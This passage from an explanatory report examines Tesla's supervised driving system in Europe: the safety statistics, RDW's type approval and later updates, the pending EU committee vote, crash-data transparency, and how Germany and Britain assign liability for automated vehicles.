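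| Road | Distance with the system | Collisions with the system | Collisions expected at the manual rate | Chance of so few if the system were no safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 16.6 million km | 0 | 3.5 | 3% |
| Other roads | 7.0 million km | 3 | 5.0 | 27% |
| All | 23.6 million km | 3 | 8.4 | 3% |

After this one correction, the system's advantage falls from 3.5 to 2.8. The highway result is fairly good evidence of fewer collisions, but the result on other roads could easily be luck. Vasquez adds that Tesla hasn't matched the drivers by age, experience or route. Early users of a new system may be unusually careful or unusually keen to test its limits.

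Tesla later published figures for five EU countries up to 26 July. It calls the comparison with manual driving like for like because both sets of figures cover the same countries and period. The Australian car site zecar still advised caution until someone outside the company had checked the data.

A much larger Tesla dataset shows a smaller safety benefit than the company's headlines suggest. *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) reports the company's results for more than 3 billion kilometres driven in 2025. Compared with manual driving, severe collisions were 45% rarer on motorways, 69% rarer on main roads, 50% rarer in cities and 40% rarer on minor roads, which are reductions by factors of about 1.7 to 3.2. In the same announcement, Tesla claimed a factor of 4.1 for all collisions in Europe. The two sets of figures cover different crashes and places, but the one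 that separates road types deserves more weight.

The gap is widest when Teslas using the system are compared with all American vehicles. Tesla Mag gives the latest North American figures as one major collision per 6.0 million miles with the system, 2.0 million in a manually driven Tesla with active safety features, and 660,000 for the average US vehicle. Tesla therefore advertises nine times fewer major collisions, but the difference is three times when the comparison is with its own manually driven cars.

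Tesla's estimate probably makes the US average look worse than it is. It counts every vehicle involved in a crash after which at least one passenger car needed towing, even a vehicle that drove away with a scratched bumper. For its own cars, Tesla counts major collisions only when an airbag or another restraint deploys. Tesla also had no national split between highways and other roads, so it used the proportions from its own manually driven fleet. It acknowledges that such assumptions could bias the result in either direction.

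Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, reports that Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers about Tesla's safety statistics and ten criticised them. AutoWeek's *Tesla heeft misleidende informatie aan RDW gegeven* summarises two of their objections. Tesla compared its crashes in which airbags deployed with US figures that include milder crashes, and its estimate of the benefits assumed that Teslas would replace all US vehicles, including lorries and motorcycles.

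Critics can also misread crash counts. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, uses federal reports to show that airbag crashes in Teslas with driver assistance rose by 186% on city and other non-highway roads in the first nine months of 2026, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. He argues that crashes grew faster than the distance driven. But the non-highway share of driving also rose, from 36% to 42%, so part of any increase in the overall crash rate reflects more driving on harder roads. These increases can't establish the title's claim that the systems are less safe than humans without a crash rate for human drivers under comparable conditions.

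Tesla also publishes measures of how smoothly its cars drive. In the Netherlands it reported 14.9 times fewer automatic emergency braking events and 8 times fewer hard swerves than in manual driving. Vasquez considers such measures more informative than three collisions because they are based on thousands of events. They are useful if they predict crashes, but they would miss a car that rolls gently to a halt in a fast lane. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in the United States in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged.

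### What Waymo's driverless record adds

Waymo's robotaxis carry no onboard supervisor, so their record comes closer to measuring the software itself, with occasional help from remote assistance. A study in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compared the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, on similar roads and in similar types of vehicle.

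Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, though the last estimate depends on very few events. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

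Waymo employees carried out the study using mileage that Waymo supplied, so outsiders can check the crashes more easily than the mileage. The study adjusted the injury rate for human drivers upward to allow for crashes they don't report. That adjustment is reasonable but makes Waymo look better. It can't explain a 96% reduction, which would still be about 94% without it.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking. Robotaxis might replace some of that traffic, but a sober person in a new car is a tougher standard. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered liability claims over 25.3 million miles, accounted for newer cars but not for sober drivers. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

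None of this establishes the risk of death, because at the US average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. The record also combines several software versions, and a good average over three years doesn't guarantee that the newest version is as safe as the one before it.

### Can monitoring and withdrawal make up for limited testing?

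No affordable test before approval can show that fatal errors are rare. RDW's assessment drew on 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with Tesla's system, and even no incidents over that distance would only rule out a rate higher than one per 600,000 kilometres. One answer is to approve the system after reasonable tests, monitor it closely and withdraw it if something goes wrong. RDW relies partly on this argument when it says it can use data from the road to investigate further or impose measures on the manufacturer.

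The argument has real merit. Rare conditions turn up in ordinary traffic that no test driver would meet, and refusing approval can also cost lives if the system is safer than the people it assists. Tesla makes that claim for Europe. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how many people a fault hurts before the withdrawal takes effect:

harm before withdrawal = harm per kilometre × kilometres per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to deploy)

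The 24 million kilometres in the 67 days after approval average about 360,000 a day. This may be too low, since Tesla had already reported 23.6 million by 5 June, or about 420,000 a day. By September the company claimed more than a million a day across five European countries. The table assumes a fault that injures one person every million kilometres.

| Total time to withdrawal | Injuries at 360,000 km a day | Injuries at 1 million km a day |
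|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 | 3 |
| 30 days | 11 | 30 |
| 40 days | 14 | 40 |

With monthly reports, a fault that appears just after one report can go unnoticed by the authority for 30 days, and the authority may then need more time to decide what to do. Faster reporting could prevent most of the injuries that happen during this delay if somebody is ready to act on the reports.

But detecting a fault sooner doesn't prevent the injuries needed to recognise it. Suppose engineers need three injuries before they can tell the fault from bad luck. The smaller fleet produces them in about eight days and the larger one in three, but three people are hurt either way. If the withdrawal then takes three days, the smaller fleet injures one more person and the larger fleet three more.

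Near misses can reveal the fault sooner than injuries do. If the fault causes a hundred near misses for every injury, the smaller fleet produces three near misses in about two hours, probably before anyone is hurt. This is the best argument for collecting more than crash data, but it holds only if the cars can recognise near misses and the same fault causes both the near misses and the injuries.

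The argument fails for rare, severe faults. A fault that kills one person per 100 million kilometres would roughly triple the Dutch death rate. At 360,000 kilometres a day, the fault would take more than two years to cause three deaths, and ordinary driving would cause one or two over the same distance. By then the developer would probably have replaced the software several times, so no single version would have been driven far enough to reveal the fault.

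The calculation also fails if harm goes unrecorded. If the cars fail to record four out of five injuries to cyclists, about 15 cyclists will be hurt before engineers receive three reports. More frequent reports would not help, because they would leave out the same injuries.

Finally, a fault may affect many cars at once, before anyone can react. Suppose an error appears when the clocks change and one in every hundred cars on the road crashes. If 2,000 cars are driving, 20 crash within minutes, too soon for even an instant off switch to prevent it. Developers reduce this risk by sending an update to a few cars before the rest. However, a two-week trial on 1% of the Dutch fleet covers only about 50,000 kilometres. A fault that injures one person per million kilometres has a 95% chance of injuring no one in that trial and then reaching every car.

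Monitoring and withdrawal therefore work best against faults that are frequent, easy to detect and slow to do serious harm. For other faults, a developer still needs to test specific dangerous situations, add independent safeguards such as a separate braking system, and limit where the cars may drive. Data from the road can't replace these measures, because it can show that they have failed only after the failure has happened.

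### Who sees the crash data

US regulators depend on companies for much of their crash data. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. The order covers a Level 2 crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla's safety statistics use a five-second window, so a crash ten seconds after the driver takes control may count as a Level 2 crash in the federal data and as manual driving in Tesla's.

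An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, which is still far quicker than an annual report. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, although they must still report one that involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. This removes many minor cases from the data, so crash totals from before and after the amendment are hard to compare.

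The order has other limits as a measure of safety. It doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so its data alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. Companies must report only the crashes they know about, so a company whose cars send data automatically will know of more crashes than a company that depends on customer complaints, and may look more dangerous. Reports can also be misleading. In 2024 NHTSA fined the robotaxi company Cruise $1.5 million for omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

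Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operational design domain, and Tesla does so extensively. Popa reports that Tesla had redacted the reasons in the two fatal crashes involving stationary cars. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report on an investigation that identified three further deaths in the same federal filings, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. NHTSA sees the full reports and can act on them, but outsiders can't tell whether crashes share a cause or judge whether NHTSA should have acted sooner.

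Under Europe's rules, the authority receives regular reports, but the public does not necessarily see them. In its letter *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked RDW how it monitors the system on the road and whether it could publish its evidence. RDW later described its monitoring in general terms, citing the commercially sensitive information that manufacturers give it. Karremans told parliament that he would see what he could share but promised nothing specific. Popa writes that the assessment has been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request.

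Some secrecy is justified because detailed sensor data or test methods could help a competitor. A monthly count of crashes by severity, with the distance driven on each type of road and the software version, seems much less useful to a competitor. These figures would be enough to repeat most of the calculations above, and an authority could publish them while keeping the technical files confidential.

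### The people in the recordings

Collecting better safety data usually means recording more video of people. Unlike the driver, a cyclist or a child on the pavement has not agreed to the car's terms. In 2023 Reuters reported, based on interviews with former employees, that Tesla staff had shared private and embarrassing recordings from customers' cars with one another between 2019 and 2022. Police in the United States have also used warrants to obtain robotaxi footage for criminal investigations.

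In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data and to collect no more than they need. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy authorities, recommends in its guidelines on connected vehicles that companies process data inside the car where possible. Many safety statistics can be collected this way with little loss of information. For example, a company that wants to know how often drivers fall asleep could have the car measure how long their eyes stay closed and send only the totals, without any images of their faces.

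Crashes and near misses are harder, because investigators may need to see exactly where the cyclist was. Blurring faces before upload protects most bystanders, but it can also remove evidence of whether a pedestrian had looked towards the car. A developer could keep the original recording for a limited time under separate access controls, and release it only to people investigating that event. But if the developer deletes recordings after 30 days and a pattern emerges after a year, nobody can check whether the same fault caused the early incidents.

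## How have European regulators assessed a car that relies on its driver?

Tesla could send its supervised system to American owners without prior approval, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. In the European Union, an authority must first grant type approval, a certificate that a vehicle or system meets the rules. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026. RDW had to judge the software and the driver together, because the design depends on a person catching the software's mistakes.

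RDW was involved in approving Tesla's Autopilot in 2015, when no clear rules for such systems existed. Swedish transport officials later complained that RDW and Tesla had "creatively interpreted" the rules, according to Dutch News' *Tesla’s Autopilot “approved in Netherlands through loophole”* (2025). An ordinary approval from one authority opens the whole EU market, so Sweden had little say. The 2026 approval was provisional and covered only the Netherlands, so other countries had time to object and Tesla had a reason to listen to them.

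In November 2025, Tesla announced that it expected RDW to approve the system in February. RDW (2025) replied that Tesla had to demonstrate in February that the system met the standards, and that it remained to be seen whether the timetable would hold. RDW approved the system two months later than Tesla had expected.

### A legal category built around the driver

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The regulation assumes that the driver is watching, so a manufacturer doesn't have to show that its software can drive safely alone. The manufacturer must still take measures against overreliance, report safety-critical incidents and report on the system's performance at least once a year, according to Electrek.

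RDW pointed out in April that BMW already had approval in Europe for hands-off driving on motorways, combined with automated lane changes. Tesla wanted approval for country roads and towns as well, where there are junctions, cyclists and oncoming traffic.

The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, explains where Tesla's system conflicts with the existing rules. The driver doesn't have to take a continuous physical part in the driving, whereas the rules require hands on the wheel outside motorways. The car may also adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit. The remaining exemptions come from the way Tesla built the software. The rules set separate requirements for functions such as keeping a lane and changing lanes, but Tesla's "end-to-end" system works as a single whole, so an inspector can't examine its lane-changing function separately.

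Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, provides a way around such conflicts. An authority may approve a new technology that breaks existing requirements if the applicant demonstrates at least equivalent safety and environmental protection. The approval is at first valid only in that authority's country. Other member states may accept it, and the European Commission can extend it to the whole EU after national representatives vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Ford took this route with BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways. The committee approved BlueCruise in March 2024 with Germany as sponsor, according to Yeniçağ's *Tesla'nın AB'den beklediği onay oylaması ertelendi*.

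### RDW's evidence, and what it was compared with

RDW examined Tesla's system for more than 18 months. In its June explanation, RDW lists over 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, and RDW checked whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate. The approval involved more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web (2026).

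Tesla's test vehicles probably drove most of that distance. A single car would have to average 600 km/h to cover 1.8 million kilometres in 3,000 hours, so RDW would have needed about a dozen cars running at once to do it itself. If most of the kilometres did come from Tesla, the check on how Tesla collected its data matters as much as RDW's own tests.

RDW compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas that met European rules but lacked the system. This was sensible because it removed most differences between the cars, but the drivers may still have differed. In Finland, Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials, and an employee looking for mistakes probably watches the road more closely than an owner who has used the system for a few months. If employees also drove the test vehicles elsewhere, the comparison shows how safe the system is with a good supervisor, but RDW also needed to know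 how safe it is with ordinary owners.

In April, RDW wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it wrote that the same monitoring made the system "at least as safe as" them. RDW gave no reason for weakening its public conclusion. The June wording is closer to what Article 39 requires, so it doesn't undermine the approval, but it gives less support to the idea that the system will make roads safer.

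Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent RDW nine questions and asked for evidence that the system adds anything to the automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires in new cars. A system could be as safe as its competitors and still not meet this standard, because nobody has shown convincingly that the competitors prevent crashes. RDW's comparison with other Teslas might provide that evidence, because those cars meet the same European rules, but RDW has published only its conclusion.

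ETSC also asked how reliably the car detects a driver holding a phone, how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use, and whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states. RDW later described testing on varied roads and in varied weather, which partly answers these questions. Its account gives no error rate for the driver monitoring, though RDW's safety claim depends on that monitoring.

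ETSC also asked about the United States, where NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's system ran red lights and failed to warn drivers when glare blinded its cameras. RDW had a better answer to this question, saying that the American and European versions differ too much for a direct comparison. If so, both the failures in America and the billions of American kilometres that Tesla cites in its favour are weak evidence about European cars. RDW based its own comparison on European driving instead.

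That choice also makes researchers' criticism of the safety statistics Tesla showed European regulators less damaging. *Ny Tesla-tilladelse møder hård kritik* (Madsen, 2026) reports that Denmark's road authority responded only that it had made a professional assessment. RDW replied more specifically that it had checked the data behind its comparison and hadn't relied solely on the manufacturer, though outsiders must still take the result on trust.

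ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) points out that Europe also has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body that investigates crashes involving these systems. The board concluded in March 2026 that overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which several European countries also allow. Without such a body, a crash in Europe could lead to a police inquiry and a confidential report to RDW but no public findings about the software.

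### How the approval divides control

The driver remains legally responsible throughout. The car monitors her attention and can temporarily lock her out of the system. Tesla must for now report to RDW every month instead of once a year, and RDW may investigate further or impose measures on Tesla.

RDW has no direct contact with the driver under this arrangement. It supervises Tesla, which supervises the driver through the cabin camera. Xinhua's *The Netherlands becomes 1st European country approving Tesla's self-driving system* (2026) cites Marieke Martens, a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology who studies how people interact with automated vehicles. She said the system may prevent human errors but may also make new ones that people have to correct, which adds a task to driving.

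Two updates in November 2026 show how RDW and Tesla share control of the software. RDW approved the first on 3 November, which changed the system's name and the speeds it allows. It approved the second on 16 November, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. The car now warns an inattentive driver sooner, and it immediately records a full violation if the driver looks away during a manoeuvre. Drivers must also keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, where that speed is legal. The hands-on rule would matter most on German motorways without a speed limit, although Germany had not yet accepted the approval.

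RDW tested both updates before Tesla could release them, but let Tesla choose the release date. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* reports that Tesla then introduced the lower speed margin without mentioning it in the release notes. Delaying a new name matters little, but delaying a change meant to slow cars down or keep drivers attentive leaves the older, riskier setting in use.

IT之家 also reports that the second update improves the underlying driving model as a whole. RDW's original evidence came from earlier software, and the more Tesla changes the model, the less that evidence applies. RDW tested the update on a track and on public roads and found no adverse effects. Those tests had to be shorter than the original 18 months of testing, because the system had been approved for only seven months.

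In the United States, by contrast, Tesla recently relaxed its reminders to drivers, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Cabin cameras monitor drivers in both markets, but European drivers get earlier warnings, largely because their regulators could withhold the approval Tesla wanted.

### Speed, the name and winter roads

The speed settings were the most contentious. Under the original approval, a driver could let the car exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. That meant 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 150 km/h on a road with a limit of 100, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. Sweden's Transport Administration wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits.

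The Danish road authority replied that the driver has full responsibility for keeping to the speed limit, according to B.T.'s *Færdselsstyrelsen efter svensk Tesla-skepsis* (2026). This settles who should pay the fine, but not why an authority should approve a function that makes speeding easier.

According to Traficom, Tesla justifies the margin above the speed limit by saying that the car sometimes misreads the limit and would then drive too slowly, and that a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster. Traficom accepts that ordinary cruise control also allows speeding. But speeding is very common in Finland, so the agency expected drivers to use the margin to speed, perhaps in situations for which Tesla had not trained the software.

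In late September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on member states to reject both the margin and the "contextual" function, which sets a maximum speed automatically. On 6 October, Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that Tesla had agreed to limit the margin to 10%. RDW approved the change four weeks later. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the margin also resets to zero each time the driver starts the car.

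The new limit removes most of the added danger. If a driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard, a car stops in about 21 metres from 30 km/h, 24 metres from 33 km/h (the new maximum in a 30 zone) and 35 metres from 45 km/h (the old maximum). The new limit is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's argument that drivers needed the margin when the car misread a sign. If the car mistakes an 80 km/h road for a 50 zone, the old margin let it reach 75 km/h, while the new one allows only 55. The driver can still go faster by pressing the accelerator, so the larger margin was probably more of a convenience than a safety measure.

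ETSC's other objection stands because the contextual function remains. The changes in the second update make speeding more deliberate but don't prevent it. The maximum-speed display now pulses when this function has set the speed, and the driver must confirm any increase with a scroll wheel. If the car then exceeds the limit, the speed sign on the screen flashes red.

EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026) reports that Nordic officials asked at a committee meeting in May whether Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" misled consumers. Germany also considered it somewhat misleading. Tesla began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites on 8 October, and the new name now also appears on the car's screen and in its manual. According to TecStudio, RDW's type-approval manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said that Tesla had applied for the change and RDW had not ordered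 it.

A more accurate name should help buyers understand what they are paying for, but its effect on experienced users is less certain. General Motors' Super Cruise has a fairly modest name, yet more than half of its regular users in the 2022 IIHS survey were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

Critics' concerns about winter roads have received the least specific answer. Traficom was concerned about sudden mistakes on slippery surfaces at higher speeds, when a driver with her hands in her lap has little time to correct a skid. It also examined overtaking on Finland's two-way roads, where bends and hills block the view. Tesla states in its manual that the system doesn't work optimally on very winding roads, yet has programmed it to overtake there.

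RDW's tests included extreme weather, and Tesla's drivers have tested the system in Finland for several years. Those tests are more relevant to Finnish roads than the 24 million kilometres that Dutch owners drove between April and June, outside winter. Finland accepted the approval in the second week of November but said it expected further improvements to keep drivers attentive. The second Dutch update appears to meet that expectation. None of its listed changes deals specifically with ice or overtaking, so on Finnish roads the system still depends mainly on an alert driver.

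### Twelve countries and one vote

Other countries could accept RDW's approval without repeating its tests. Lithuania and Estonia accepted it in May, and Denmark on 9 June. Motori Magazine's *Tesla guida assistita, voto UE rinviato al 15 dicembre* (2026) lists 12 countries where the system was legal by late November: Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Slovenia.

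These 12 decisions all relied on RDW's file, so they aren't independent safety assessments, and an error in the file would affect every country that accepted it. Finland also questioned Tesla and RDW for months about Finnish roads. Denmark's authority judged that the system improves safety, as other assistance systems do, and stressed the driver's responsibility, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Danmark godkjenner Tesla-selvkjøring*.

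ETSC had asked other governments to wait for open deliberation and evidence from Dutch roads before accepting the approval, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). Waiting would have exposed fewer people to any undetected fault, but it would also have slowed the collection of evidence, particularly from places that differ from the Netherlands, such as Finland.

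Extending the approval to all 27 member states requires the support of at least 15 of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The committee discussed the system in May, June and October 2026 without voting. The October agenda allotted it 25 minutes, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026). The Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, and the draft agenda mentions a "possible vote". The new date still stood as of 2 December, according to Grassi's *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*.

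The population requirement is the harder one to meet. The first row below uses UNN's figures, and the others use rounded national populations.

| Countries in favour | Number | Population | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven that had accepted the approval by September | 7 | 53 million | 12% |
| The 12 that had accepted it by late November | 12 | 129 million | 29% |
| Those 12 and Germany | 13 | 212 million | 47% |
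| Those 13, Spain and Poland | 15 | 298 million | 66% |

A country's decision at home doesn't bind its vote in the committee. Germany has not accepted the approval but has promised to support it in the committee, while France says it won't authorise the system as it stands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. If France and Sweden both voted against, Tesla would need support from Spain or Poland, because the remaining countries together represent only about 63% of the population.

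A vote in favour would also affect other carmakers. Article 40 of the same regulation would require the Commission to start adapting the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that this turns a decision about one product into a major policy decision, taken in closed meetings where outside groups cannot formally comment.

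This is ETSC's strongest argument about the process. Confidentiality is reasonable while an authority examines a company's software, but much harder to justify when governments are deciding whether drivers across Europe may take their hands off the wheel in towns.

### What a rejection would mean for cars already using the system

Reuters reported that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals already granted, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). These provisional approvals would lapse six months after a refusal, according to B.T.'s *Teslas førerassistentsystem må nu bruges i Danmark* (2026).

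Traficom says the committee needs a weighted majority to reject an application as well as to approve one, so too few votes in favour would not necessarily amount to a refusal. If neither side reached that majority, the EU's general rules for such committees would let the Commission amend its proposal or take it to an appeal committee. The provisional approvals would presumably remain valid in the meantime.

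After a refusal, owners would keep their cars and presumably the basic assistance functions that Tesla offers elsewhere in Europe. Tesla could switch the supervised system off remotely, country by country. Traficom decided that most cars need no inspection when they receive the system through an update, and removing it the same way should be as simple. A subscriber in Denmark could stop paying the expected monthly fee of 750 kroner, but someone who had bought the system outright would have to seek a refund from Tesla.

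The law is less clear about whether Tesla would have to switch off the supervised system after a refusal. Article 39 still allows vehicles built in line with a provisional approval to be sold and registered, provided they were built before the approval lapsed and the country had accepted that approval. That makes sense for a car with an unusual physical part, which the owner can't easily replace. But many Teslas received the supervised system through an update after leaving the factory, and Tesla can remove it the same way. A government could argue that the exception protects the car but not the software function, while an owner could argue that it protects both.

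The six-month period would also be hard to defend if member states had rejected the system as dangerous. At the million kilometres a day that Tesla claimed in September, its cars would cover another 180 million kilometres before the approvals lapsed. RDW could impose measures sooner, but it would have to act against a system it had itself judged safe. If member states objected only to part of the system, such as the contextual speed function, Tesla could use the six months to remove that function and reapply.

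## Whom does the law hold responsible when nobody on board is driving?

A Tesla driver in Europe remains legally responsible even while the software steers. If nobody on board has that responsibility, lawmakers have to decide who compensates an injured person, who, if anyone, can be prosecuted, and who must keep the vehicle safe, which may all be different parties.

### Germany: the keeper pays and a person supervises

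In 2021 Germany allowed Level 4 vehicles on its roads, but only in operating areas that a state authority has approved. The law replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor" who works outside the vehicle. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a study by the German parliament's research service, states that the supervisor must be a human who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it to carry out. A remote adviser who cannot switch the vehicle off would therefore not qualify.

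The law also prescribes how the car and the supervisor interact. If the car can't continue without breaking traffic law, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which German law defines as stopping in the safest place possible with the hazard lights on. It then sends the supervisor possible manoeuvres and the data she needs to judge them. If she orders a different manoeuvre, the car must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. Passengers can deactivate the car too. If the radio link fails or an intruder gains access to it, the car must stop by itself.

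Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice, an ability that German law would require. However, this ability offered little protection in the Austin school bus case.

The main party who pays is the *keeper*, not the supervisor. The keeper is the person or company that runs a vehicle on its own account, which for a robotaxi would usually be the fleet operator. It is liable for injuries and damage even if nobody did anything wrong. The only exception is force majeure, which doesn't normally include a software fault. Liability for injuries is limited to €10 million, twice the usual amount, and an injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

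The supervisor is liable only if she carelessly or deliberately neglected her duties. A human driver is in a weaker position, because German law presumes she was at fault unless she shows that she took proper care. This presumption also applies at Level 3.

Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observed that the law puts its duties mainly on keepers, and that people who only wanted a car for private use could hardly meet them. The keeper must arrange regular maintenance and a daily check before the car sets off. The bill put before the Bundestag assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such cars for the foreseeable future.

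Industry also finds the duties heavy. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) to a full inspection every 90 days and a compulsory test drive as part of the daily check, since modern cars diagnose themselves. If each test drive took ten minutes, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need about 167 hours of driving a day, or 21 people working full shifts. But self-diagnosis can miss faults its designers didn't anticipate, so Bitkom's argument would be stronger with figures on how often test drives reveal faults the car missed.

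There is little experience to settle the point. On 27 April 2026, the federal motor authority told the parliament's research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Driverless vehicles there were still running under separate test permits. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained approval for Level 3 systems and sold them for around €6,000, but announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them because of high costs and weak demand.

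### The remote driver is a driver

Germany has separate rules for people who steer a vehicle from an office, set out in the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. One early user is a Berlin car-sharing service, which can now deliver rental cars to customers' doors, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*.

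Under the ordinance, the remote driver is the legal driver while she controls the vehicle or is supposed to. The presumption of fault should therefore apply to her, although it does not apply to a technical supervisor. She must be at least 21, work for the keeper, and have held a European licence for that class of vehicle for three years without a break. She must be physically in Germany, can drive only one vehicle at a time, and must keep to the legal limits on driving hours.

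The ordinance also sets an official limit on latency. The delay of the picture and the delay of the command may add up to 0.2 seconds. Above that, the remote driver has to slow down until the car covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds

At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay grows to 0.25 seconds, the remote driver must slow to 40 km/h to keep to that distance. If the delay is 0.25 seconds in each direction, or 0.5 seconds in total, she must slow to 20 km/h. The formula covers only the delay in the link, and the driver's reaction time adds to it.

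The keeper must also commission and pay for independent research on how remote driving affects traffic and the remote drivers, with a final report due 36 months after the vehicle is registered. If the keeper drops the research, the federal motor authority must revoke the permit.

None of these conditions applies to someone who only advises the software, so a company has a good reason to classify its remote staff as advisers. Koopman's dispute with Waymo over the word "driver" matters because that classification can affect whether the conditions apply.

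### Britain: an immune user and two accountable companies

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* first assigns responsibility to the company behind the automated system. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally in the places and conditions for which the government authorised it. The entity must be of good repute and financially sound, and the government must name it in a public register. The vehicles must drive at least as well as "careful and competent human drivers".

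The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when the automated feature is on. She is in a position to take control but isn't exercising it, much like the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car. While she has this status, she commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it speeds or runs a red light.

Her immunity has limits, and most of them follow from what she can control:

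- It covers only the driving. She still needs a licence, and she still commits an offence if she is drunk.
- If the car demands that she take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The car must still deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it breaches that requirement she is protected from the consequences.
- She loses it if she has deliberately tampered with the car so that the feature works outside the authorised places and conditions. The Tesla owners who bought activation devices would get no help from it.
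- It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that she has chosen to walk away from.

A suspension can be imposed remotely and take effect as soon as the government notifies the company, perhaps while thousands of people are on the road. The Act therefore lets a user keep her immunity if she could not reasonably have known about the suspension. In court, though, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time. The best evidence is likely to be the car's own data, which she may need the company to supply.

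On journeys without a user-in-charge, a second company, the "licensed no-user-in-charge operator", has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. One company could fill both roles. If a car travels with nobody in control and no such operator overseeing it, whoever uses it commits an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if somebody dies.

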